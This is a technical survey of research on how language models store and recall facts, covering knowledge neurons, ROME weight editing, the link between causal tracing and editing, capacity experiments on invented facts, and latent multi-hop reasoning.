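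A neuron can score well by helping with the grammar of a particular prompt. Dai and colleagues therefore used about nine wordings of each fact and kept only the neurons that scored well on most of them. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations.

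When Dai and colleagues set a fact's neurons to zero, the probability of the right answer fell by an average of 29% of its original value. Doubling the neurons' activations raised it by 31%. Neurons chosen only for being highly active had almost no effect. But the suppression test largely repeats how the neurons were selected, since they were picked for raising the answer's probability when they switch on. In a more independent check using sentences from the web, the neurons had an average activation of 0.485 when the sentence contained both the subject and the masked answer, and 0.019 when it contained the subject without the answer.

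They also tried to change facts by rewriting the neurons' values:

v′ = v − e(old answer) + 8 · e(new answer)

Here e is a word's embedding. The edit made the new answer BERT's top prediction for 34.4% of the facts, and for none when applied to random neurons. The edit puts the new answer directly into a neuron's value, so it could work with any neuron that is active enough on the prompt, whatever the value contained before. Random neurons may fail simply because they are inactive.

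### The same neurons for different facts

*What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (2024) was an early challenge to this interpretation. In *Darkness Visible* (April 2026), Balogh applied the attribution method to the last MLP of the 12-layer GPT-2. For each of 20 factual prompts, Balogh listed the 20 neurons, out of 3,072, with the highest attributions. Eight neurons each appeared in 16 to 19 of the lists, although the lists for "Paris" and "Jupiter" should differ if the top neurons stored individual facts.

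Setting a prompt's 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. The probability rose for 17 prompts, hardly changed for two and fell for one. Many of these neurons promote common words such as "the" and "in", which compete with the answer. Balogh concludes that the neurons route information, strengthening or weakening candidates already in the residual stream rather than supplying the fact.

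The rise is puzzling, because switching off one neuron with a positive attribution should lower the answer's probability. But removing 20 neurons together can have a different effect, and a ranking that ignored the sign of the attribution would also select neurons that lower the answer's probability. The comparison with BERT is also inexact, because Dai and colleagues searched all layers and kept about four neurons that recurred across several wordings, while Balogh took 20 neurons from one layer for each prompt.

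Two further tests fit the routing account. Copying the 20 neurons' activations between prompts about two countries never transferred the capital, though Balogh tried only five pairs. Balogh also measured what the layer's neurons alone contribute to the output, leaving out a group of 27 that seemed to do the routing. These contributions put the right word in the top ten for only 18 of 160 factual prompts. The successes included "300,000 km per", where few next words make sense, but none of the 15 prompts about capitals.

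These results are a good reason not to treat high attribution in the last layer as evidence that facts are stored there. They have less bearing on the middle layers, where other studies place most factual recall, and Balogh found no similar group of routing neurons in the other 11 layers. Balogh suggests that weight edits also work by changing routing, but this goes beyond the evidence because researchers usually make those edits well below the last layer.

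### Neurons for single subjects

A neuron could also belong to a subject, and so affect many facts about it. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for neurons that respond to a name whatever the prompt asks about it. They used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and recorded every neuron's activation at the last subject token. After standardising these activations against 399 general prompts to get z, they ranked the neurons by:

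stability = (mean of z)² / standard deviation of z

A neuron with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5 scores 24. With a standard deviation of 3, it would score 12, because its response depends more on the rest of the prompt.

They did this for 200 well-known subjects in seven models. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5 for 99% of the subjects. Different spellings of "Barack Obama" usually had the same top neuron, and "Paris" had the same one in several scripts. But Madrid and Atlético de Madrid also share a top neuron, as do Troy and Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, and they measured at the last token, so some of these neurons may respond to a word more than to a particular subject.

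To suppress a neuron, Yona and colleagues multiplied its activation by factors as low as −3. For the Obama neuron, this cut the score for recalling facts about Obama from 1 to 0.123, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 neurons, a test of this kind substantially reduced recall about the neuron's own subject without causing a general breakdown. A negative factor makes the neuron add the opposite of its usual vector, which does more than remove it. The result therefore shows that the neuron can disrupt recall, but not how much recall depends on it in a normal run.

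Yona and colleagues also tested whether activating one neuron could replace the subject's name. For a question about Obama's spouse, for example, they used the prompt "Who is the spouse of X?", set the hidden state at X to an average over many subjects, and then activated the neuron for Obama. They tested 109 questions for which the model ranked the right answer in its top five when given the name. The answer was in the top five for 63.3% of these questions with the right neuron active, and for 1.8% with only the average state or with another subject's neuron. The 63.3% is somewhat optimistic, because they chose the best of nine activation strengths for each subject. The highest strength was 200 times the neuron's usual departure from the average.

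The effects were much weaker in other model families:

| Model | Subjects whose neuron passed the suppression test (of 200) | Of these, subjects that also passed an activation test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

Outside the Qwen family, the top neurons were also spread over more layers and tended to be in later ones. Choe and colleagues had found that early attention has unusually large effects at the subject's position in Qwen-based models, so these models may process names differently from other models.

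Yona and colleagues describe the Obama neuron as an access point and don't conclude that it contains everything the model knows about Obama. In their account, the neuron adds a vector identifying the subject, which later parts of the model use to look up the facts. This fits Nanda and colleagues' finding that, for athletes, several early MLPs had to process the combined name before a linear map could reliably read the sport.

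### Rewriting a fact in one layer

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to argue that middle-layer MLPs recall facts, then tested the idea by changing the weights of one MLP. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the MLP's second weight matrix as a key-value memory. Each key is the pattern of activations across all the MLP's neurons at the last subject token, so a fact doesn't need its own neuron.

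*Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) gives the example of moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to New York. ROME makes such an edit in three steps:

1. It runs the model on about 50 short random texts, each followed by "Eiffel Tower", and averages the neuron activations at the last token of the name. This average is the key k.
2. It searches for an MLP output v that makes the model complete "Eiffel Tower is located in" with "New York". A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "Eiffel Tower is a".
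3. It changes W so that the key k produces the output v.

The third step has an exact solution:

W′ = W + Λ · (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, records which neurons tend to be active together. Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk), which is v, as intended. For another subject with key q, the output changes by the same vector v − Wk, multiplied by:

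spillover = (kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

If the spillover for the Louvre is 0.02, its MLP output receives 2% of the change. The edit has rank one because it can shift outputs along only one direction.

Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL 7,500 separate times, inserting one false fact each time. After the edit, the new answer was more probable than the old one in practically every case, and in 96.4% of cases when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the old answer was still more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. With the knowledge-neuron method, the new answer was more probable in only 28.7% of cases, barely more than the 22.2% in the unedited model.

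The edits also affected longer texts. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that Curie collaborated with "a fellow physician". It still gave astronomy as the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan.

Meng and colleagues then tried edits at different layers and tokens. Edits carried over best to new wordings when made at the last subject token in the middle layers. The best results were at the 18th layer, close to the peak from causal tracing. They took this agreement to confirm that the MLPs there store facts. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes their paper as the first to prove that models store facts in locally editable modules.

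However, the search for v only optimizes for making the rest of the model output "New York", without locating the old fact. Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any middle MLP could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit at layer 18 doesn't show that the original fact was stored there.

### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

Meng and colleagues compared tracing and editing results averaged over many facts. Both averages can peak in the middle layers even if tracing doesn't predict where a particular fact is easiest to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues therefore compared the two results for each fact.

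They used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, which has 28 layers, completed correctly. For each fact, they applied causal tracing to windows of five MLPs and took the largest effect at any token as the tracing effect of that layer. They also edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers, one at a time, and measured success as a share of the maximum possible gain:

rewrite score = (P′(new) − P(new)) / (1 − P(new))

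P and P′ are the new answer's probabilities before and after the edit. Raising the probability from 2% to 99% gives a score of about 0.99.

If edits worked by overwriting a stored fact, an edit at layer 6 should work better for facts with a strong tracing effect there. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, where researchers usually apply ROME to GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT normally edit, but both methods still worked well on those facts.

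Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to predict the rewrite score. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. These figures are less decisive than they look, because average scores were above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Most of the variation therefore probably comes from that one layer, and there were few failures elsewhere for tracing to predict.

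The results for reworded prompts avoid much of this problem because success varied more. The choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variation, and adding the tracing results raised this to 30.3%. The link between tracing and editing success also stayed weak with GPT-2 XL, with a second collection of facts, and with a method that zeroes MLP outputs instead of causal tracing. It was no stronger for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

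Inserting a false answer may be the wrong kind of edit for testing where the true one is stored. Hase and colleagues tried four other kinds of edit, using ROME, MEMIT, and ordinary further training of either one layer or five. The last column gives the most that tracing added for any of the four methods.

| Type of edit | Goal | Extra variation explained by tracing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
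| Error injection | Give a chosen wrong answer | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Give the answer the model produced with a noisy subject | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make the right answer less probable | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make the right answer more probable | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Give the right answer despite a noisy subject | 3.2 |

The link was clearest for fact forcing, especially with ordinary training. This edit is the most like causal tracing because both start with the same damaged subject and try to restore the right answer. Tracing results therefore seem to help a little in choosing where to repair a damaged input. Even for this task, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose the layer.

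Hase and colleagues still consider causal tracing useful for finding where hidden states carry information about a fact. They object to using it to choose which layer to edit, and to using a successful edit to confirm where a fact is stored. They tested only short English prompts and models with at most 6 billion parameters.

### How an edit can work away from the stored fact

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override a fact stored in other layers. Suppose three layers each add 2 points to the score of "Paris". Editing a fourth layer to add 10 points to "New York" will change the answer without altering the first three.

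Another explanation is that the edit acts at a stage that recall depends on. Later positions get most of their information about the tower from the hidden states at "Eiffel Tower". Changing those states before attention copies information from them can therefore change the answer, wherever the model stored the original fact. This would explain why edits work so well at the last subject token in the middle layers.

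It doesn't explain why edits at layer 25 of GPT-J also scored above 96% on average. Only three layers of attention remain above the edited MLP. In the late layers of other models that Agarwal tested, the final position hardly depended on the subject's position. These edits may therefore create a route that ordinary recall barely uses. The search for v could find such a route because it rewards any output that leads to the new answer.

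Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested how well such a search works at arbitrary locations. They studied truthfulness in general, not single facts, in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. When they used a simple method to change the outputs of attention heads, editing 16 heads selected by probes worked much better than editing 16 random ones. But when they trained the changes to be as effective as possible, random heads often did just as well, and nearly matched training the whole model. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five were about as effective, and none of those five had a high probe score. A successful edit at one location is therefore weak evidence that the edited behaviour is localised there, unless equally well-optimised edits fail elsewhere.

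In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested the override explanation on facts. After ROME had edited a model, they set some of the edited matrix's weights to zero and checked whether the old answer came back. They trained a single mask, which selects the weights to zero, on 3,000 separate edits and tested it on 1,700 others. In GPT-2 XL, zeroing 10% of the weights made the original answer more probable than the new one again for 82% of the unseen edits. The figure was 79% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 68% for Qwen2.5 7B.

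When Holmov and colleagues applied the mask before editing, the success rate of edits fell from 98% to 38%, so different edits rely on many of the same weights. They conclude that edits suppress old facts without erasing them. They argue that the edited weights produce an unusually strong signal, which draws too much attention in later layers.

There is good evidence that the old information survives, but it may survive in the edited layer itself, because ROME adds a correction to the original weights W rather than replacing them. Subtracting the whole correction would restore the original model exactly, wherever it stored the fact. So if disabling much of the correction with a mask brings back the old answer, that doesn't show that another layer supplied it.

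The strong signal may also partly come from a flaw in the original ROME code. *Memory in Large Language Models* reports that a corrected version, which uses the averaged key throughout, makes changes about a tenth as large. But Holmov and colleagues' masks also reversed most edits by MEMIT, which did far less damage to GPT-2 XL's general predictions.

### Telling storage from access and routing

Suppose changing a component in a middle layer stops a model from saying that Paris is the capital of France. The component could store the fact, give access to facts about France, or route an answer that another layer has supplied. These roles predict different results in further tests:

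| Role | What reaches the component | What its removal should damage |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The country and perhaps the relation, but not yet the answer | This fact and any others stored there |
| Access | Enough of the name to identify the country | Most facts about France |
| Routing | A state that already contains the answer | Answers about many unrelated subjects |

By these criteria, the neurons in Qwen2.5-7B look like access points, because suppressing one affects several facts about the same subject. The neurons in GPT-2's last layer look like routing, because they recur across unrelated subjects. The BERT neurons are harder to classify. They differ between facts, as they would if they stored them, but most are in the top layers, where the answer may already be present, a possibility Dai and colleagues didn't test.

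A single component can also have more than one role, and a model can spread one fact over thousands of neurons that each store parts of many other facts. Removing one neuron might then do little, and removing a large group would damage unrelated facts. With these results, neurons that store facts could look like neurons that route information.

It is also difficult to check whether the answer has already reached a component, because the logit lens can miss an answer that is there and a probe can learn the answer from its training labels. Weight edits don't avoid this problem, because they only show how new weights can change a model's output. To find out which weights changed when the model first learned a fact, researchers need to compare the model before and after that training.

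## Invented facts and formal models of storage

To compare a model before and after it learns a fact, researchers have to control what it learns. That is nearly impossible with text from the web. A model that can name Abraham Lincoln's birthplace may have learned it from a biography or from that exact question and its answer. Some researchers therefore train models on invented facts, so they know every fact in the training text, how often it appeared and how it was worded. If they choose the facts at random, they can also calculate how much information the model has stored.

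### How wording changes where a fact can be read

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and generated six-sentence biographies that gave each person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They trained a 12-layer model with 124 million parameters on these texts. They fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on questions about the other half.

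When trained on one biography per person, the model could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the new questions correctly. It did best on birth dates (33%), which always came straight after the name. When trained on five biographies per person, worded differently and with their sentences shuffled, it answered 96.6% correctly.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes on the top layer's hidden states just before each of the six attributes. For the model trained on one biography per person, a probe for the employer was correct about 2% of the time at earlier positions and almost always correct just before the employer's name. For the model trained on five varied biographies per person, probes could predict all six attributes at the first of these positions, before the text had mentioned any of them. The first model seems to have learned something like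 "the person with this birth date and this university works at Meta", and a question about the employer includes neither the birth date nor the university.

These probes show which token positions hold a fact, but not which layers, because they used only the top layer. Other studies found that models look up facts at the subject's name. The probe results suggest that this may partly result from training texts that state the same fact in many ways, and that it may not hold for a fact that always appeared in one wording.

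Whether a model can answer questions about a person also depends on how other people's biographies are worded. Allen-Zhu and Li added five varied biographies for each of another 100,000 people to the training data and fine-tuned the model on questions about those people. Accuracy on questions about the people with only one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books instead did not have this effect. A model may therefore link obscure facts on the web to names if the texts containing them resemble texts about better-known people.

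A model can also store a fact without being able to use it in every kind of prompt. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, taught a two-layer model eight attributes for each of 256 invented subjects. The model could complete texts like those in its training data, but it failed almost completely on lists of the form "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," where it had to infer which attribute to give. After fine-tuning on lists covering half of the subjects, it succeeded on the rest. Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, built an MLP that already held the facts and kept it fixed while they trained the attention part on similar lists. Eight lists were often enough for high accuracy. A model can therefore learn to answer without any change to the weights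 that hold the facts.

### Bits per parameter

In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much models can store. A university chosen at random from a list of 300 carries log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits, so they could add up the information in all the facts and compare it with the size of the model:

capacity = bits of facts stored / number of parameters

When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the capacity was about 2 bits per parameter across a wide range of model sizes, depths and widths. With 100 appearances, it fell to about 1 bit. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain together. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, which Morris and colleagues obtained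 by separating memorisation from generalisation.

Storing each parameter in only 8 bits did not reduce the capacity, so facts took up about a quarter of the available space. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that models must pack facts compactly across all their layers. This is a good argument against a single storage layer in a model near capacity, but a model with room to spare could still concentrate its facts in a few layers.

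Models without MLPs also stored nearly 2 bits per parameter after each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training. Other weights can therefore hold facts, but this doesn't show that they do when a model also has MLPs.

A model's capacity for facts also depends on what else is in its training text. When seven-eighths of the training text was useless, the capacity for facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Putting a marker, similar to a website's name, in front of the useful texts reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

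### Facts in attention or MLP weights

In the simplest key-value memory, each fact has its own neuron. An associative memory can fit more facts into the same weights by letting them overlap. It gives every input x a vector e(x) and every answer a vector u, then adds up one matrix per fact:

W = Σ u(answer to x) · e(x)ᵀ, summed over all inputs x

Multiplying W by the vector for France gives:

W · e(France) = u(Paris) + Σ (e(x) · e(France)) · u(answer to x), summed over all other inputs x

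If all the input vectors were perpendicular, the second term would be zero, but only d perpendicular vectors fit into d dimensions. Random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the other answers add only a little noise and "Paris" can still match best. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that a matrix of d² weights can store a number of facts roughly proportional to d², as long as each input has a different answer. An MLP's capacity is also roughly proportional to its number of weights.

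They then proved that a one-layer transformer can recall every fact about S subjects and R relations if either its attention part or its MLP has enough weights. The number needed is roughly proportional to S × R. When they trained such models, the number of facts stored grew in proportion to the total number of weights, and extra attention weights could largely make up for a smaller MLP.

In the version without an MLP, attention raises the scores of all answers linked to the subject and all answers linked to the relation, and only the right answer gets both increases. This closely resembles the subject heads and relation heads that Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia. However, the method works only if no two relations share an answer. Suppose Ada was born in London and works in Paris, while other people work in London. If the question is where Ada works, both cities are linked to both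 the subject and the relation, so their scores tie.

Nichani and colleagues also proved that simplified models learn the relation before the subject. For a while during training, such a model answers a question about the capital of France with the capital of a random country. Vasudeva and colleagues saw the same order in their two-layer model, which learned to give the right type of attribute before it learned to give the right attribute.

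Finally, they proved that the weights have to grow with the number of facts, because each random answer takes up a certain number of bits. The proof leaves out the embeddings, which they fixed at random values that contain no facts.

### Facts in the embeddings

In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel and colleagues show what a model can do when training is free to change the embeddings. In their construction, N subjects each have one answer for each of R relations. Every possible answer gets a code made of 1s and −1s, and a subject's embedding consists of the codes for its R answers, laid end to end:

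e(subject) = [code of answer 1, code of answer 2, ..., code of answer R, 0]

The relation's embedding is zero except for the last entry, which contains the relation's number. Attention adds this embedding to the subject's. A small MLP then compares the relation's number with the position of each code, keeps the matching code and sets the others to zero. The MLP contains no facts and does the same thing for every subject.

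Each code needs 6 log₂ N entries. Among random codes of this length, it is possible to find N that differ enough for each to match itself better than any other. The embedding dimension d is therefore:

d = 6R · log₂ N + 1

For a million subjects (N), log₂ N is about 19.9, so ten relations (R) need about 1,200 dimensions. Doubling the number of subjects adds only 60 more. The MLP's width also grows only with R · log N.

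The total number of parameters does not shrink in the same way, because the embedding matrix needs a row for every subject. A million rows of 1,200 numbers hold ten million facts in 1.2 billion numbers. Random facts can't be compressed, so at about 20 bits each they need at least 200 million bits somewhere in the model. The construction moves the facts from the MLP to the embedding matrix. This saves computation, because the model looks up only one row for each subject but has to run its whole MLP for every token.

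Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer models on random facts about 4,096 subjects to see whether training finds a similar solution. With 128 dimensions, the models learned all the facts for up to 16 relations. When the embeddings stayed frozen at random values, 16 relations took 512 dimensions. The formula guarantees that 1,153 dimensions are enough for this case, but the trained models needed fewer. The trained embeddings also don't need a separate block for each answer. Each embedding is approximately a sum of vectors, one per answer, and a linear map for each relation can recover the right one.

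They then tested whether the MLP had stored any of the facts, using a freeze-and-swap experiment:

1. They froze the trained model and invented a new random set of answers.
2. They used the linear maps in reverse to calculate embeddings that contained the new answers.
3. They replaced the subjects' old embeddings with these and asked the model about the new facts.

The frozen model answered many of these questions correctly without further training. An MLP that had memorised the old facts should have done no better than chance, and models trained with frozen random embeddings scored at about chance. This is good evidence that the embeddings stored the facts and the MLP only selected among them.

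Models with too few dimensions tended to answer a different question about the same subject, such as giving "French" for the capital of France. With 48 dimensions and 16 relations, a model got 59% of the facts right, and 84% of its errors were of this kind. Ravfogel and colleagues compare these errors to hallucinations in large language models, but their example, a model that gives the wrong capital city, is closer to the errors of Nichani and colleagues' half-trained models.

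### Deep models and names of several tokens

In these one-layer models, every subject is a single token. A real model has no single embedding for a name of several tokens, so its early layers must first combine the tokens into one vector, as Nanda and colleagues found for athletes in Pythia 2.8B.

Later layers could select from that vector much as the small MLP selects from an embedding. But the weights of the early MLPs would have to supply the facts, and their number would have to grow with the number of facts, as in Nichani and colleagues' account. The two theories may therefore describe successive stages of recall in a deep model, though no experiment has yet tested this directly in a large one.

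Ravfogel and colleagues give some evidence that tokenization matters. They trained a one-layer model on sentences about real people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. When each word was a token, linear maps recovered 71% of the answers from the subjects' embeddings. In a similar model with a single token for each name, linear maps recovered over 97%.

They also fitted linear maps at every layer of pretrained models, from the subject's hidden state to the output matrix's vector for the answer's first token. In one test, they used facts from T-REx, a collection drawn from Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata, and kept only those each model could recall. At the best layer, the maps ranked the right token first for 53 to 55% of facts, compared with 14 to 18% for always choosing the most common answer. Accuracy peaked about 75% of the way through the layers in all three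 models (Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B).

The peak is an average over relations, and its location varies. On Ravfogel and colleagues' collection of facts, the best layer in five models ranged from a quarter of the way up to the top, depending on the model and the type of subject. The peak also comes much later than the layers needed for recall. At 75% of depth, it would be around layer 24 in Llama 3.1 8B, whereas Hochman and colleagues could usually stop processing the subject after about layer 5 without changing the answer. Part of the difference may come from the target of the maps, since hidden states in higher layers tend to be closer to the form that the output matrix takes as input.

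### Why two-step questions are harder

To answer "Who is the mother of the wife of Tom?", a model has to identify the wife before it can look up her mother. If layer 12 supplies the wife's identity, only the layers above it can do the second lookup. If the weights that link her to her mother are all in layers 5 to 10, the model could identify Tom's wife, and could identify her mother when asked about her by name, but could not answer the combined question.

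Ravfogel and colleagues worked out what a transformer needs to answer questions with k steps. Their constructions show a trade-off between capacity and depth:

| Method | Layers | Embedding dimension grows with | MLP width grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer, facts in MLPs | k | k + log N + log R | N · R |
| Immediate answer, facts in embeddings | k | Rᵏ · log N + k | Rᵏ · log N |
| Written intermediate steps | 1 | R · log N + k | R · log N |

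If the MLPs store the facts, each of the k layers needs its own complete copy of them to do the next lookup. If the embeddings store the facts, each subject's embedding has to contain the answer to every possible chain of questions. With ten relations, that is 100 answers for two-step chains and 10,000 for four-step chains.

Ravfogel and colleagues also proved that a model that answers immediately needs either large embeddings or many bits in its other weights. They did this by counting the different sets of facts a model must be able to represent. If the embeddings are too small to help much, the number of bits needed in the other weights grows at least as fast as N · log N. This requirement disappears only when an embedding has room for all Rᵏ chains. For embedding sizes in between, they proved a weaker lower bound, which they suspect is too low.

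Writing out the steps removes the problem because the model's output becomes part of its next input. Once the model has written the wife's name, it can look up her embedding, which contains the answer about her mother. This second lookup starts from the first layer, so the model needs only one copy of each fact.

In experiments with 2,048 subjects, a one-layer model that wrote out its steps was almost perfect even with 16 relations and four steps. A model that answered without written steps became much less accurate as the number of relations and steps grew. It also had only one layer, while the constructions for immediate answers use k layers, so the experiment doesn't show how much extra depth would have helped.

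### Two-step questions in pretrained models

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested Llama 2 on 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They looked for two steps: identifying the singer, Stevie Wonder, and recalling his mother. For the first step, they changed the song from "Thriller" to "Superstition" and checked whether the logit lens score for "Stevie" rose. In tests like this, the score rose about 70% of the time, against 50% by chance. For the second step, they increased this score artificially and checked whether the model's output moved closer to its answer for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The output moved closer about 60% of the time.

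Both steps worked together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. The rate varied widely by question type, and for up to 23% of the types both steps worked more than 80% of the time. Larger models were better at the first step but hardly any better at the second.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, measured when each step happens. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the intermediate answer is John Lennon and the final answer is Yoko Ono. They used Patchscopes to look for Lennon at the last token of "Imagine" and for Ono at the final position. The table gives the average layer at which each first appeared, counting only the cases where they found it. The wrong answers to the combined question are limited to cases where the model answered both single questions correctly.

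| Model | Number of layers | Intermediate answer, final answer right | Intermediate answer, final answer wrong | Final answer, when right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 |

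In every model, the intermediate answer appeared before the final answer, as it must if the model takes two steps. The layer estimates may be too low, since the second run in Patchscopes can complete unfinished processing. Biran and colleagues suggest that the model fails when the first step finishes too late, but the delay is small or absent in several of the models.

Their intervention gives better evidence. They took a hidden state from a later layer, put it back into an earlier layer at the same position, and let the model continue, so the layers in between processed it again. For up to 66% of the questions a model had got wrong, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. This is an upper limit on what the method could fix, because they tried many combinations and counted the best one. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) also cites evidence that later layers often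 fail to use an intermediate answer the model already retrieved.

A right answer doesn't prove that a model took both steps. A model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born might answer correctly just by associating her with the United States. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training text.

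Testing models with invented facts rules out such shortcuts more reliably. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that, without writing out the steps, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o could not combine two invented facts they had learned through fine-tuning, though they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one, possibly because real facts appear in many training texts and become available in more layers.

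Models also struggle when the prompt supplies the facts, so storage can't be the only difficulty. A newer part of the series by Allen-Zhu and Li, *Physics of Language Models* (2026), tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years and listed other people born in the same year as one of the three. Every model could repeat a stated birth year at least 99% of the time. Finding the birth year of one of the other people took two steps, and guessing would be right a third of the time. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50% on this question, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of other text.

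Larger commercial models do much better. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death, and required an immediate answer. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-step questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Gemini 3 Pro also got 34% of the three-step questions right, but no model did clearly better than chance with four steps. Google doesn't let users switch off Gemini's written reasoning, so Greenblatt used a workaround and notes a small chance that the model still produced hidden reasoning.

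For these Claude and Gemini results, Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, which raised Gemini's accuracy on two-step questions from 46% to 60%. The added numbers give the model more token positions, but no more layers and no intermediate answers. A shortage of layers therefore can't fully explain the model's errors without them.
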